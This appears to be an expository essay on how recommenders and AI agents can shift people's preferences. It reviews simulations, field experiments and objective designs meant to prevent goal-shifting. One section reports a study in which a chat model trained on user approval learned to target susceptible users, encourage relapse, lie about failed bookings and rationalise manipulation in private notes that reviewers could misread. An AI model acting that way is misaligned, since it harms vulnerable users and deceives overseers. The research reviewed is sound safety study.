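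In this setup, all users start near 130 degrees. $\beta$ depends on a user's tastes and peaks at 80 and 270 degrees, so users at those points choose more predictably than their neighbours. The system can get more engagement from predictable users, which gives it an incentive to move users toward those peaks.

The researchers compared a short-sighted system with one that used reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement. They scored each by users' preferences at the time, which is the ordinary measure of engagement, and by two baselines: users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed if shown random items, a stand-in for having no recommender. They also trained penalized versions of both systems to do well on all three scores, weighted equally.

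| Scored by | Short-sighted | Long-term | Short-sighted, penalized | Long-term, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Long-term training raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49. But the value of what users ended up consuming, judged by their initial tastes, was slightly negative. The system had pushed nearly all users into one small region of the circle. The short-sighted system pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly. With random recommendations, users stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

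The penalty reduced the long-term system's engagement by about 30%, to 5.28, and raised its score under people's initial preferences to 6.21. Part of that improvement is expected because the researchers trained the system on the same scores they used to judge it. The short-sighted system's engagement went up with the penalty, and its behaviour was somewhat arbitrary, so the trade-off between engagement and leaving people's tastes alone isn't fixed.

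A real company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and picked, and used it to predict how a new system would change them. The model overestimated how well the unpenalized long-term system would score by users' initial preferences, predicting 1.28 when the true score was −0.08. But it correctly ranked the penalized system above the unpenalized one. A company could have used it to choose between the two systems, but not to estimate how much harm the worse one would do.

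The setup made preference shifts likely. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose it so that a long-term system would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will have this property. Their users adopt whatever tastes are convenient, and those tastes lie on a circle with two spots where people are especially predictable. This makes it easy for the system to raise engagement by changing what users like. The result shows that ordinary training for engagement can produce a system that shifts preferences when this increases engagement. Data from real users is needed to tell how often real feeds allow this.

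### Keeping a lesson back

An agent can also gain by not teaching. *Nudge versus Boost: Agency Dynamics under Libertarian Paternalism* (Hertwig and Ryall, 2020) models a policymaker who repeatedly deals with someone prone to a bias. Each time, the policymaker can do nothing, nudge the person by exploiting the bias, or boost them, which permanently removes the bias and uses no resources. The policymaker and the person want the same outcome in only some situations.

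While the bias lasts, the policymaker can steer the person every time. After a boost, the person does what suits them, and the policymaker gets the preferred outcome only when the two agree. Let $p_A$ and $p_C$ be how often agreement and conflict come up, and $g_A$ and $g_C$ how much is at stake for the policymaker in each. The expected payoffs per period are

$$\text{always nudge}=g_Ap_A+g_Cp_C,\qquad \text{after a boost}=g_Ap_A-g_Cp_C$$

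If the policymaker ever disagrees with the person being nudged, always nudging earns the policymaker more than boosting. If the two agree on 95 days in 100 and each day is worth one point, nudging earns 1 point a day and boosting earns 0.9. The policymaker never boosts, even on a day when both would benefit equally from it, because boosting today would take away the option of nudging tomorrow.

One of the paper's worked examples is an elderly man whose symptoms mean colitis in 95% of cases and colon cancer in the other 5%. He wants natural remedies for colitis and conventional treatment for cancer. A test identifies either disease correctly 90% of the time, but because cancer is much rarer, about two-thirds of the results that indicate cancer are false alarms. He doesn't realise this. If he trusts the test, he makes the right choice by his own standards 90% of the time, and a lesson in probability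 would raise that to 95%. The policymaker would rather he took drugs for colitis and avoided aggressive cancer treatment at his age. The policymaker's best strategy is to withhold the lesson and nudge him, after which he makes the right choice by his own standards only 10% of the time. The policymaker may sincerely believe that this is good for him.

Hertwig and Ryall also find conditions under which the policymaker boosts. If nudges don't work in situations where the policymaker and the person agree, a boost is the only way to get the right result there. Boosting becomes worthwhile when those situations matter enough or the policymaker cares little about the future. Accountability can also encourage boosting. In a version with three periods and a bonus for a good record, the policymaker starts by nudging and may switch to boosting after bad results if it can still earn the bonus. If the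 person happens to do well despite the nudges, the policymaker keeps nudging.

The person's preferences never change in this model, so it can explain why an agent withholds teaching but not why it shifts someone's goals. The explanation also requires a conflict of interest. An agent that earns a point for every object in whichever tray the operator chooses has no reason to hide the lag. An agent that earns extra for tray C does, because an operator who doesn't understand the lag will accept a pull toward tray C as the arm's usual behaviour instead of noticing the difference and resisting.

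### Language models trained on approval

The recommender simulation represented a person with a handful of numbers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) moved closer to a real product by training a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs up and thumbs down from users played by other language models. In each round, the model talked with these users, and the researchers then trained it toward answers that got a thumbs up and away from those that got a thumbs down.

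They chose four kinds of conversation in which bad behaviour might please someone for a while.

| Conversation | What got approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about an urge, such as taking drugs again | Support for the urge | To encourage it |
| A user wants a flight or a table, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To say the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
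| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good experience right after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks a loaded political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The model had been through safety training and behaved well at the start, except in some of its advice on harmful actions. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and it also appeared in models from another family, Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters.

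In the first version, every user could be won over by bad answers, which isn't realistic for people seeking help with an addiction. In a later version of those conversations, only some users were susceptible, as few as 2%, and the rest gave feedback that rewarded good advice. The model learned to identify the susceptible users from their background descriptions. It encouraged them and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. Training favoured this because treating everyone the same way would have lost the approval of either the 2% or the 98%.

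The problem is hard to find when few users are susceptible. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A company that spot-checked a hundred conversations would see two with susceptible users on average, and would have about a 13% chance of seeing none.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data barely reduced the harm in the conversations about urges, even when it made up three-quarters of the training set, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from lying, but the model learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

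These conversations last one or two exchanges. Training over up to ten steps was unstable and didn't increase the harm much. As with clickbait, the agent gets its reward almost at once, rather than by changing a person now to earn more later, so a short horizon doesn't prevent the harm.

The study also doesn't measure preferences. The users with urges already had them, the would-be travellers formed a false belief, and the undecided users made a different decision. None of the simulated users existed after the interaction, so no new preference could last. The finding about targeting does apply to preference shifts. If some people's goals are easier to move than others', an agent can learn to move only those people, and an average over all its users may hardly change.

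Some evidence has since come from real users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter people, and the company listed a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the likely causes. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users rated potentially harmful conversations better than average. A developer who trained on such ratings without correcting for this would reward some of the conversations it should worry about most.

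### Incentive, intent and behaviour

Carroll, Chan and colleagues recommend separating the question of whether an agent meant to change someone from whether it had an incentive to and whether it did. They count a behaviour as intended if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour will affect some objective. Calling a behaviour intended in this sense describes how the system works and doesn't excuse the people who built it.

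| | What it depends on | How to check it for the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The reward and the setting | Work out whether moving operators to tray C would earn more |
| Intent | How the agent arrives at its actions | Change which tray pays best and see whether the pull changes with it |
| Behaviour | What happened to the people | Compare operators who had the agent with those who practised alone |

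An incentive to shift someone's preferences, a learned tendency to do so, and an actual shift can each occur without the others. An agent that trained too briefly can have the incentive but not act on it. An untrained agent that moves a robot arm at random might, by luck, pull an operator toward tray C ten times in a row, and the operator might come to like it there. A model that learned from internet text may copy a salesman's tricks even though its reward never favoured them.

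Reading a language model's reasoning may not settle the question of its intent. Williams and colleagues let their trained model write private notes before it answered. With susceptible users, the model almost always used the notes to justify its harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while openly planning to manipulate them, and only rarely gave a plainly harmful motive. The researchers had not used such notes in training. They compare the result to motivated reasoning in people, who can justify almost anything they are already inclined to do.

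The notes a model writes before answering aren't proof of its intent, because earlier studies found that they may not reflect how it reached the answer. A reviewer who relied on them for reassurance could see only kind intentions and approve a model that was encouraging people to relapse.

Changing the situation is a better test, and it also works for agents that write nothing down. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal to identify agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions had different effects. For the arm, a tester could move the trays so that tray B is the easiest to reach, then continue training. If the agent starts pulling operators toward tray B, the reward is driving the pull. If it keeps pulling them toward tray C, the cause may be a habit from earlier training or a badly calibrated motor, but the operators still need protection from it.

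## What recommender systems have done to users' preferences

In the simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed nearly all its users toward the same few tastes. Nobody has yet shown or ruled out that deployed recommenders do this to real people. Experiments have found that recommendations have clear effects, but mostly on things other than what people want.

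Suppose a podcast app recommends a true-crime show to someone who has never heard of it. They may learn that the show exists and that they would probably enjoy it, which changes a belief. They may give it five stars because the app predicted five stars, which changes what they say they like. Or, after a year of such recommendations, they may want true crime more than they otherwise would have, and choose it even when picking a book from a friend's shelf. Only this last change is a preference shift, but the app's records could look much the same in all three cases.

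### Ratings that follow the number on the screen

There is strong evidence that recommendations change what people say they like. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, a 2011 workshop paper by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, reports three laboratory experiments, which a journal published in 2013 as *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*

In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Most also saw a prediction, attributed to a recommender system, that they would give it either 1.5 or 4.5 stars. The researchers had made up both numbers.

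| Prediction shown | When | How the message described the system | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Before watching | No caveat | 3.48 |
| 4.5 | After watching | No caveat | 3.43 |
| 4.5 | Before watching | In early development | 3.08 |
| None | | | 3.22 |
| 1.5 | Before watching | In early development | 2.83 |
| 1.5 | After watching | No caveat | 2.88 |
| 1.5 | Before watching | No caveat | 2.78 |

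Among people who saw the number beforehand without a caveat, the high and low groups differed by 0.70 stars, or 0.71 standard deviations.

The second experiment used a real recommender, which picked a programme for each of 197 people and predicted their rating. Some people saw the true prediction, some saw none, and others saw one that the researchers had raised or lowered by 1.5 stars. On average, people who saw a raised prediction rated the programme 0.40 stars above the true prediction, and people who saw a lowered one rated it 0.12 below, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations. Seeing the true prediction made no difference compared with seeing none.

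In the third, 61 people rated jokes. Each saw 40 jokes with predicted ratings, 30 of which the researchers had altered by between 0.5 and 1.5 stars. On average, people's ratings moved by 0.35 stars for every star of alteration. The effect varied a lot between people, and a few people's ratings tended to move away from the altered prediction. The television experiments imply a weaker effect, of about 0.23 and 0.17 stars per star.

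Probably none of this changed what people wanted. A predicted rating shown after the episode can't affect how much someone enjoyed watching it, yet it shifted ratings about as much as one shown beforehand. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the effect probably arises when people decide what rating to give, though with about thirty people per group, they could have missed a modest difference in timing. When the message described the system as in early development, the gap between ratings given after high and low predictions shrank to 0.25 stars and was no longer significant. This suggests that people treat a prediction from a system they trust as evidence about their own opinion.

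A later review, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022), describes experiments in which people named their own price for songs. Raising the displayed rating by one star raised the price people would pay by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first. That makes it harder to dismiss the effect as careless form-filling. But buyers might have taken a high rating as a sign that the song would grow on them, and so paid more because of a belief rather than a changed preference.

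The review also reports that lists of top recommendations had no discernible effect on later ratings if they didn't show predicted ratings. So the predicted rating seems to matter more than the recommendation itself. Little research has checked whether the effect lasts even a day. Researchers could ask the sitcom viewers to rate the episode again two weeks later, without showing them a number, and offer them a choice between the next episode and something else. This would show whether the number had changed anything besides their first answer.

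Even if nobody's preferences change, the effect distorts the data that companies use to check their systems. Suppose a recommender predicts 4 stars for a film that someone would have given 3. If seeing the prediction raises their rating to 3.35, the measured error falls from 1 star to 0.65. The company then overestimates the system's accuracy and trains the next version on the distorted rating. An auditor who looked for preference shifts in star ratings could also be misled, since users of different recommenders see different predictions.

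### What YouTube and Spotify set out to optimize

Companies have built recommenders that optimize over long horizons, which creates an incentive to change users. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes one used at YouTube. It chose among millions of videos and was trained by reinforcement learning on users' responses to earlier recommendations, such as clicks and viewing time.

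A follow-up by Google researchers, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, builds on that system and sets out what it maximizes. If the user responds to a recommendation at time $t$, the system credits it with

$$R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,r(s_{t'},a_{t'})$$

where $r$ is the user's feedback on the item $a_{t'}$, given their interests and situation $s_{t'}$. A video therefore earns credit for what the user does afterwards as well as for the first click. This is a discounted version of the real-time reward that gave a system reason to convert Bob.

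The 2021 system also rewards introducing people to new interests by multiplying $R_t$ by a constant greater than 1 when a recommendation leads to a discovery. An item can count as a discovery when its topic differs from everything in the user's history and the user responds well. An item the user ignores earns nothing, however unusual it is. The researchers tested this on a commercial platform with billions of users, using the number of casual users who became core users as a sign of long-term satisfaction.

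The stated aim was to widen what people watch, but the bonus depends on which interests are new to the system. A user's first click on a jazz video earns the same bonus whether they have loved jazz since school or have just come to like it. The number of casual users who become core users doesn't distinguish these cases either, since people may use a platform more because it has started recommending what they always liked.

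Spotify's podcast recommender has an even longer horizon. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024) hypothesize that much long-term satisfaction comes from habits, such as returning to a show whenever a new episode appears. They found that the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with. If 30% of listeners would try show A and hear two episodes over the next two months, while 20% would try show B and hear ten, recommending A yields 0.6 episodes per person and recommending B yields 2. A system that counted only first listens would still pick A.

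To estimate this, the system predicts whether someone will respond to a recommendation, how that would change their history with the show, and how much listening would follow. In one trial, it raised the listening time attributable to recommendations by 81% over 60 days among the users it affected. Earlier systems mostly used shorter time horizons. Maystre and colleagues mention a news recommender with a discount factor of 0.4 and a product recommender with one of 0.9. A reward ten recommendations away therefore counted for about 0.01% of an immediate one in the news recommender and 35% in the product recommender.

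Spotify designed its system to change what people do for months, but a new habit doesn't necessarily mean that a listener's preferences have changed. They may have found a show they would have loved at any time in the past ten years. The 81% figure also comes from comparing two ways of recommending, so it doesn't show what people would have listened to without recommendations. To find a preference shift, Spotify would have to compare its listeners with similar people who hadn't used the system, and check whether the two groups came to want different kinds of shows.

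### Films people didn't know they would like

A field experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't host them, comes closest to separating information from taste. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, followed more than 1,000 users for six months. They took the 750 films the site would have ranked highest for each user and randomly divided them into three groups. The site could recommend films in the first group. It never recommended films in the second, but it brought them to users' attention by asking in surveys how good they expected the films to be. It neither recommended nor asked about films in the third.

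| Treatment of the film | Chance that the user watched it | Chance that they opened its details page |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Mentioned in a survey | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Recommended, and eligible for the surveys | 3.0% | 5.7% |

The site would have ranked all these films highly for the same person, so the difference doesn't come from recommending better films. Mentioning a film to people had little effect on whether they watched it, but recommending it made them more than twice as likely to watch it as only mentioning it did.

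Users' expectations help explain why. People were more likely to watch a film when they were confident it would be good. When they were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them surer and moved their expectation toward the site's prediction. The study probably underestimates this change in beliefs, because the later survey of expectations did not include anyone the recommendation had persuaded to watch the film.

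Most of this looks like learning. A user who watches a film because they now expect to enjoy it has changed an instrumental preference by changing a belief, and may like the same sorts of film as before. But the experiment can't show that tastes stayed fixed, because Aridor and colleagues assume in their model that each person has a fixed match with every film and only has to find out what it is. It's also possible that users' stated expectations drifted toward a number on the screen, as people's ratings did in the laboratory experiments. That wouldn't explain why so many more users opened the film's details page, though, so at least some of the effect goes beyond survey answers.

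MovieLens also has no commercial reason to push one film over another. A site that earned more from some films could use the same trust to give people false expectations, and they might watch more of those films without coming to prefer them.

### Political views on a copy of YouTube

Much of the public argument about recommenders concerns politics, and the best-known worry is that YouTube leads people to ever more extreme videos. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that tested this with nearly 9,000 people. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), describes the design and covers three experiments with 7,851 people.

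The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, along with recommendations copied from YouTube. Participants answered questions about their views and came back a week later. After a first video, they chose each later one from four suggestions, watching up to five videos in total. For some people, most suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got an even mix of both sides.

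The slanted suggestions changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed on the site, but had little effect on their views about the policy or their dislike of the other party. The researchers made the slant stronger than YouTube's own, so the result is good evidence against large, quick effects. But the sessions averaged only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues say their design can't rule out effects from long exposure or on unusually susceptible people.

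### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran a longer experiment on a real platform in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

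| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Kept algorithm on | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top policy priorities that Republicans favour | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Think the criminal investigations into Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Don't have a positive view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

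Switching the algorithm on moved an overall index of political views 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (p = 0.004), while switching it off moved the index by only 0.02, which was not significant (p = 0.453). The switching-off comparison had about three times as many participants, so a smaller sample doesn't explain the difference. Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

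Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm has a lasting effect because it changes whom people follow. It led some users to follow conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in a chronological feed. The chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched. Lasting changes in whom people follow could also explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from switching off their algorithms. If this explanation is right, part of the lasting effect comes from the list of accounts a person follows rather than from a change in the person.

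However, the experiment didn't switch the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again. The conclusion that its effects last comes from comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds before the study, or at least hadn't changed the default. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but acknowledge that the groups may differ in ways they couldn't observe. People who choose a chronological feed may care more about controlling what they see and react more strongly when they lose that control.

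It is also unclear whether the algorithm changed what people wanted. The ranking of policy priorities is the closest of these measures to a preference, but someone who sees more posts about crime may rank it higher because they now believe crime is rising, while still wanting the same thing, to live somewhere safe. Giving participants accurate crime figures and asking them to rank the issues again would have helped to separate changes in belief from changes in preference.

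### A sleep reminder that kept people up

Behaviour can also change for weeks because of something the recommender has learned. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that tried to get users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it gave extra prominence to clips of celebrities telling viewers to get some rest, but only for randomly chosen users.

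Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the platform stopped promoting the clips. Luo and colleagues attribute this to users discovering tastes they already had. The platform had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to find out they liked such videos. When these people responded to the sleep reminders, the recommender began showing them more celebrities, and they stayed up to watch.

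On this account, the recommender's estimate of its users' preferences changed while the preferences themselves stayed the same. To separate this explanation from persuasion and novelty, the researchers compare users who had seen different amounts of celebrity content before the campaign and trace how feeds changed afterwards. But weeks of watching celebrities could also make someone fonder of them, and viewing records can't easily distinguish an old taste from one the new feed has strengthened. A test outside the app, in which people chose between celebrity and other videos after seeing samples of both, would be more informative.

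The experiment also suggests that a platform's good intentions are a poor basis for judging its recommender. In its chosen message, the platform asked people to use it less, but the recommender still learned from whatever held their attention.

### Why people read this record differently

Sceptics of the idea that recommenders change preferences can cite several small or null results. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes a researcher who found that randomly following YouTube's recommendations would probably lead people to less radical content than they usually watch. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which viewers often reached political videos through links on other sites, and viewers of extreme channels tended to be subscribers already. On this reading, people mostly have their preferences before they use a recommender, which helps them find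 what they were looking for.

That is good evidence against the claim that a few hours of recommendations will turn an ordinary viewer into an extremist, but weaker evidence against the claim that recommenders slowly change people's tastes. Some audits of YouTube use automated accounts, which can show what the algorithm recommends but have no preferences to change. The trials with people are short compared with the years many users spend on these platforms, and they measure political attitudes, clicks or viewing time.

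Trial length matters more when a recommender's effects fade slowly. Suppose a recommender shifts a taste by 0.01 standard deviations a week. If nothing fades, the shift reaches about half a standard deviation in a year, which would be large. If half of the accumulated shift fades each week, it never exceeds 0.02. The shift after one week would be 0.01 in both cases, and by the rule of thumb of $16/d^2$, a one-week trial would need 160,000 people per group to have a good chance of detecting it. A null result from a short trial therefore doesn't rule out a serious long-term effect, though it isn't evidence of one either.

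Results may also depend on what researchers change in a feed. Science Media Centre Spain published an expert's comment on an experiment that moved hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds. The expert argued that changing how much people see of each side often does little, while changing how much hostility they see measurably affects how they feel about the other party. The experiment measured only short-term effects, and it ran during the most heated part of the 2024 American election, so the effect may be smaller at other times.

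Outside researchers rarely control the algorithms they study. Liu and colleagues had to build a copy of YouTube's site. Gauthier and colleagues could switch X's algorithm on or off but couldn't change what it optimized, and X could have altered it during the study without telling them. Platforms can run much better experiments, but the published results from Spotify's experiment and the one with the sleep reminders are mainly about how much people used the product. According to *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), such obstacles lead most researchers in this area to rely on simulations, whose results depend on the assumptions built into them.

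Politics may also be a poor place to look for the predicted drift. Many people have held their party loyalties for decades and hear about politics from family, colleagues and the news. A preference for one kind of podcast over another is probably easier to change, and fewer other influences compete with the recommender. The simulation was about tastes of this kind, but none of these field experiments measured them separately from what people knew and what the platform showed them.

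### What a decisive study would need

To test whether a recommender's reward causes users' preferences to shift, researchers need to vary that reward. Suppose a video app recruits new users who agree to a year-long study. One group gets a recommender trained to maximize engagement over several months, another gets one trained to maximize engagement with only the next video, and a baseline group gets random videos. In the first group, the reward includes a small bonus for showing cooking videos to half the users and gardening videos to the other half. If users' tastes shift toward whichever topic carried the bonus, the reward is causing the shift.

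The researchers should measure those tastes away from the app, before the study and several times during it. They could let everyone sample the same cooking and gardening videos, without predicted ratings, and then choose between a free cooking class and a free gardening class. They also need to ask what people expect of each topic before and after recommendations, since someone may choose gardening only because they have seen a hundred good gardening videos and assume that all cooking videos are dull. Platforms don't ordinarily collect such beliefs, as *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) points out.

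At the end, everyone would get a new account that follows nobody and a recommender with no data about them. If the groups still choose different classes after several weeks, the difference is probably in the people. If their viewing differed before the reset but their choice of class never did, the difference in viewing probably came from their accounts or the recommender's data about them. The researchers should also remove the recommender for some users halfway through, to see whether any shift fades, and count individual changes of first choice as well as measuring averages.

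A study would need about 6,400 people per group to detect a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, and a large platform could easily recruit that many. A site like MovieLens would be more independent, but the 2022 experiment there had only a little over 1,000 users. Researchers who split that many users into two equal groups could expect to detect shifts of about 0.18 standard deviations or more.

The study would try to change what people like, so it should use harmless topics and tell people beforehand that the recommender may favour one of them. Naming the topic at the start might lead people to resist it or play along, so the researchers could name it at the end, and then ask those who took up gardening whether they are still glad they did.

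## Choosing an objective that allows teaching but not goal-shifting

A designer who wants an agent to teach people without shifting their goals needs an objective that rewards only the teaching. Giving the agent a point for each object that lands in the operator's preferred tray also rewards changing that preference. Over ten rounds, the agent scored 7.0 points by teaching the operator about the lag and 7.7 by getting them to prefer tray C. Designers can change this objective in several ways, and they can combine the changes.

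### Reward only changes that someone can check

The simplest remedy is to reward changes toward something measurable, as Tian and colleagues did when they taught people the arm's physics. Nobody then has to decide what the operator should want, and steering the operator toward tray C brings no reward.

This works only where there is a fact to measure, and it doesn't determine which facts the agent teaches. If the designers also reward the agent for the number of objects that land, it could describe every advantage of tray C and never mention tray A's. The operator's beliefs would all become more accurate, and the operator might well switch trays.

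Kanwal and Tran propose a weaker rule that can limit any reward. For every belief $b$ that affects what a person wants, the expected error $\mathcal{E}$ must not grow from one step to the next:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})\right]\le\mathcal{E}(b_t)$$

The rule covers only factual errors, not moral disagreements. It would stop Alice's assistant from telling her that a dangerous diet was fine. Taken strictly, it would also forbid some good lessons. For example, a robot that exaggerates the lag to make it obvious may make the operator overestimate the lag for a minute before getting it right. Checking beliefs only at the end of a lesson would allow such lessons, but it would also let the agent mislead people until then.

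Carroll and colleagues also mention the option of scoring each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct. The agent would then gain nothing by deceiving someone about how well things went. But designers would have to separate beliefs from preferences in the data, which current methods for learning rewards mostly don't do.

### Stop the agent from gaining by changed preferences

An agent that helps with a task often has to represent what the person wants, so designers can't always leave preferences out of its model. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) keep preferences in the model but give the agent no credit for changing them. They call a part of the world, such as political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action.

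Let $a$ be the agent's action, $Z_a$ the course that the person's preferences would take after it, and $Z_{\bar a}$ the course they would take after some default action $\bar a$. In simplified notation, the two objectives are

$$\text{ordinary}=U(a,Z_a),\qquad \text{path-specific}=U(a,Z_{\bar a})$$

An ordinary agent chooses $a$ partly for its effect on $Z$. A path-specific agent plans as though the person's preferences will follow their default course regardless of how it acts, so it has no reason to change them.

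The paper illustrates this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent plans as though the person will stay put, so it expects pushing to achieve nothing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, though, the agent takes the short path.

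In the tray example, the agent would plan as though the operator will want tray A for all ten rounds. Teaching then scores 7.0. Getting the operator to switch to tray C scores only 0.5, because nothing lands in tray A after the first round. If the operator later switches to tray C for their own reasons, the agent can update its plan and help them with that.

The designer has to treat the operator's goal, but not their knowledge of the lag, as delicate. If the whole operator counts as delicate, the agent plans as though the operator will never learn anything, so teaching scores 5, the same as leaving them alone.

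Designers must also choose the default course. They can simulate what would happen under some trusted policy, write down a rule for how preferences usually develop, or hold preferences at their current values. Holding them fixed is easiest, but the starting point then shifts whenever the person's preferences do. If the agent accidentally nudges the operator toward tray C ten times, each nudge becomes part of the next plan's starting point.

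Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a recommender simulation by Krueger and colleagues, in which users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Preferences drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Preferences still drifted, though, and even random recommendations moved them somewhat.

So removing the incentive to change people doesn't ensure that they stay the same. The method is safe only if preferences are also stable, meaning that actions not meant to change them are unlikely to do harm. The paper gives an example where the videos a user finds most interesting would also radicalize them. A recommender that optimizes only for the user's interest will then radicalize them, even though it has no incentive to.

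The designer also needs a causal diagram of how the agent affects the person, and a way to observe the person's state of mind. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't reveal the effects the objective requires, so the designer has to simulate them or make further assumptions. Deciding what counts as delicate is also an ethical choice.

### Cap the size and speed of shifts

If an agent may shift people by accident, designers can limit the shift itself. Kanwal and Tran propose an influence budget. They compare a person's preferences $\theta_t$ under the agent's policy $\pi$ with their preferences under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

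$$\Delta_t=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_t\le B,\qquad \Delta_t\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{for all } t$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance, $B$ the total budget and $\delta_{\max}$ the largest gap allowed at any step. The right baseline depends on the setting. It is often minimal intervention, but for education they suggest a human tutor. A maths program could then make pupils keener on maths without using any of its budget, if a human tutor would have had the same effect.

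If nobody can observe preferences directly, they suggest comparing what people choose in a fixed situation, such as the guaranteed-delivery test. Suppose operators would send 90% of deliveries to tray A without the agent and 70% with it. Summed over ten sessions, this gap of 0.2 uses 2.0 of the budget. A gap of 0.4 that disappears after five sessions uses the same amount.

It makes sense to penalize lasting shifts more, but the formula's sum ends with the last session. A gap of 0.4 that opens in that session adds only 0.4 to the penalty, even if it lasts for years. Designers should therefore keep counting the gap after the agent has gone.

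Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{\max}$ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap, so an agent could open the whole permitted gap in one session. Capping the difference between $\Delta_t$ and $\Delta_{t-1}$ would limit speed. The formula also compares averages, in which opposite shifts cancel out. Measuring the distance for each person before averaging would prevent this.

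Even with these repairs, a cap applies regardless of why a preference changed. It permits any manipulation that stays within the limit, and an agent that gains from shifting people's preferences will shift them as far as the cap allows. It also blocks large changes that people would welcome. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline works for preventing manipulation but not for cases such as addiction, where the person is already on a harmful course. They don't say how large $B$ or $\delta_{\max}$ should be.

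A cap can still work when designers have misunderstood what their agent gains from changing people. It is therefore better as a safeguard on top of another objective than as the main protection.

### Reward the ability to reach many goals

An agent might avoid the question of what people want by rewarding how much their actions affect what happens, a quantity called empowerment. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), researchers at Berkeley and Princeton developed an earlier version of this approach. They measure how much information a person's action $a^H$ in state $s$ carries about a future state $s^+$, then add it up over time:

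$$I(a^H;s^+\mid s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a^H)}{P(s^+\mid s)}\right],\qquad \mathcal{E}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,I(a^H_t;s^+\mid s_t)\right]$$

Suppose an operator is equally likely to push toward tray A or tray C. If the arm always goes to the tray the operator pushes toward, each push carries one bit of information about where the object ends up. If the arm goes to the wrong tray one time in ten, each push carries about 0.53 bits. If the agent takes every object to tray C, each push carries zero bits.

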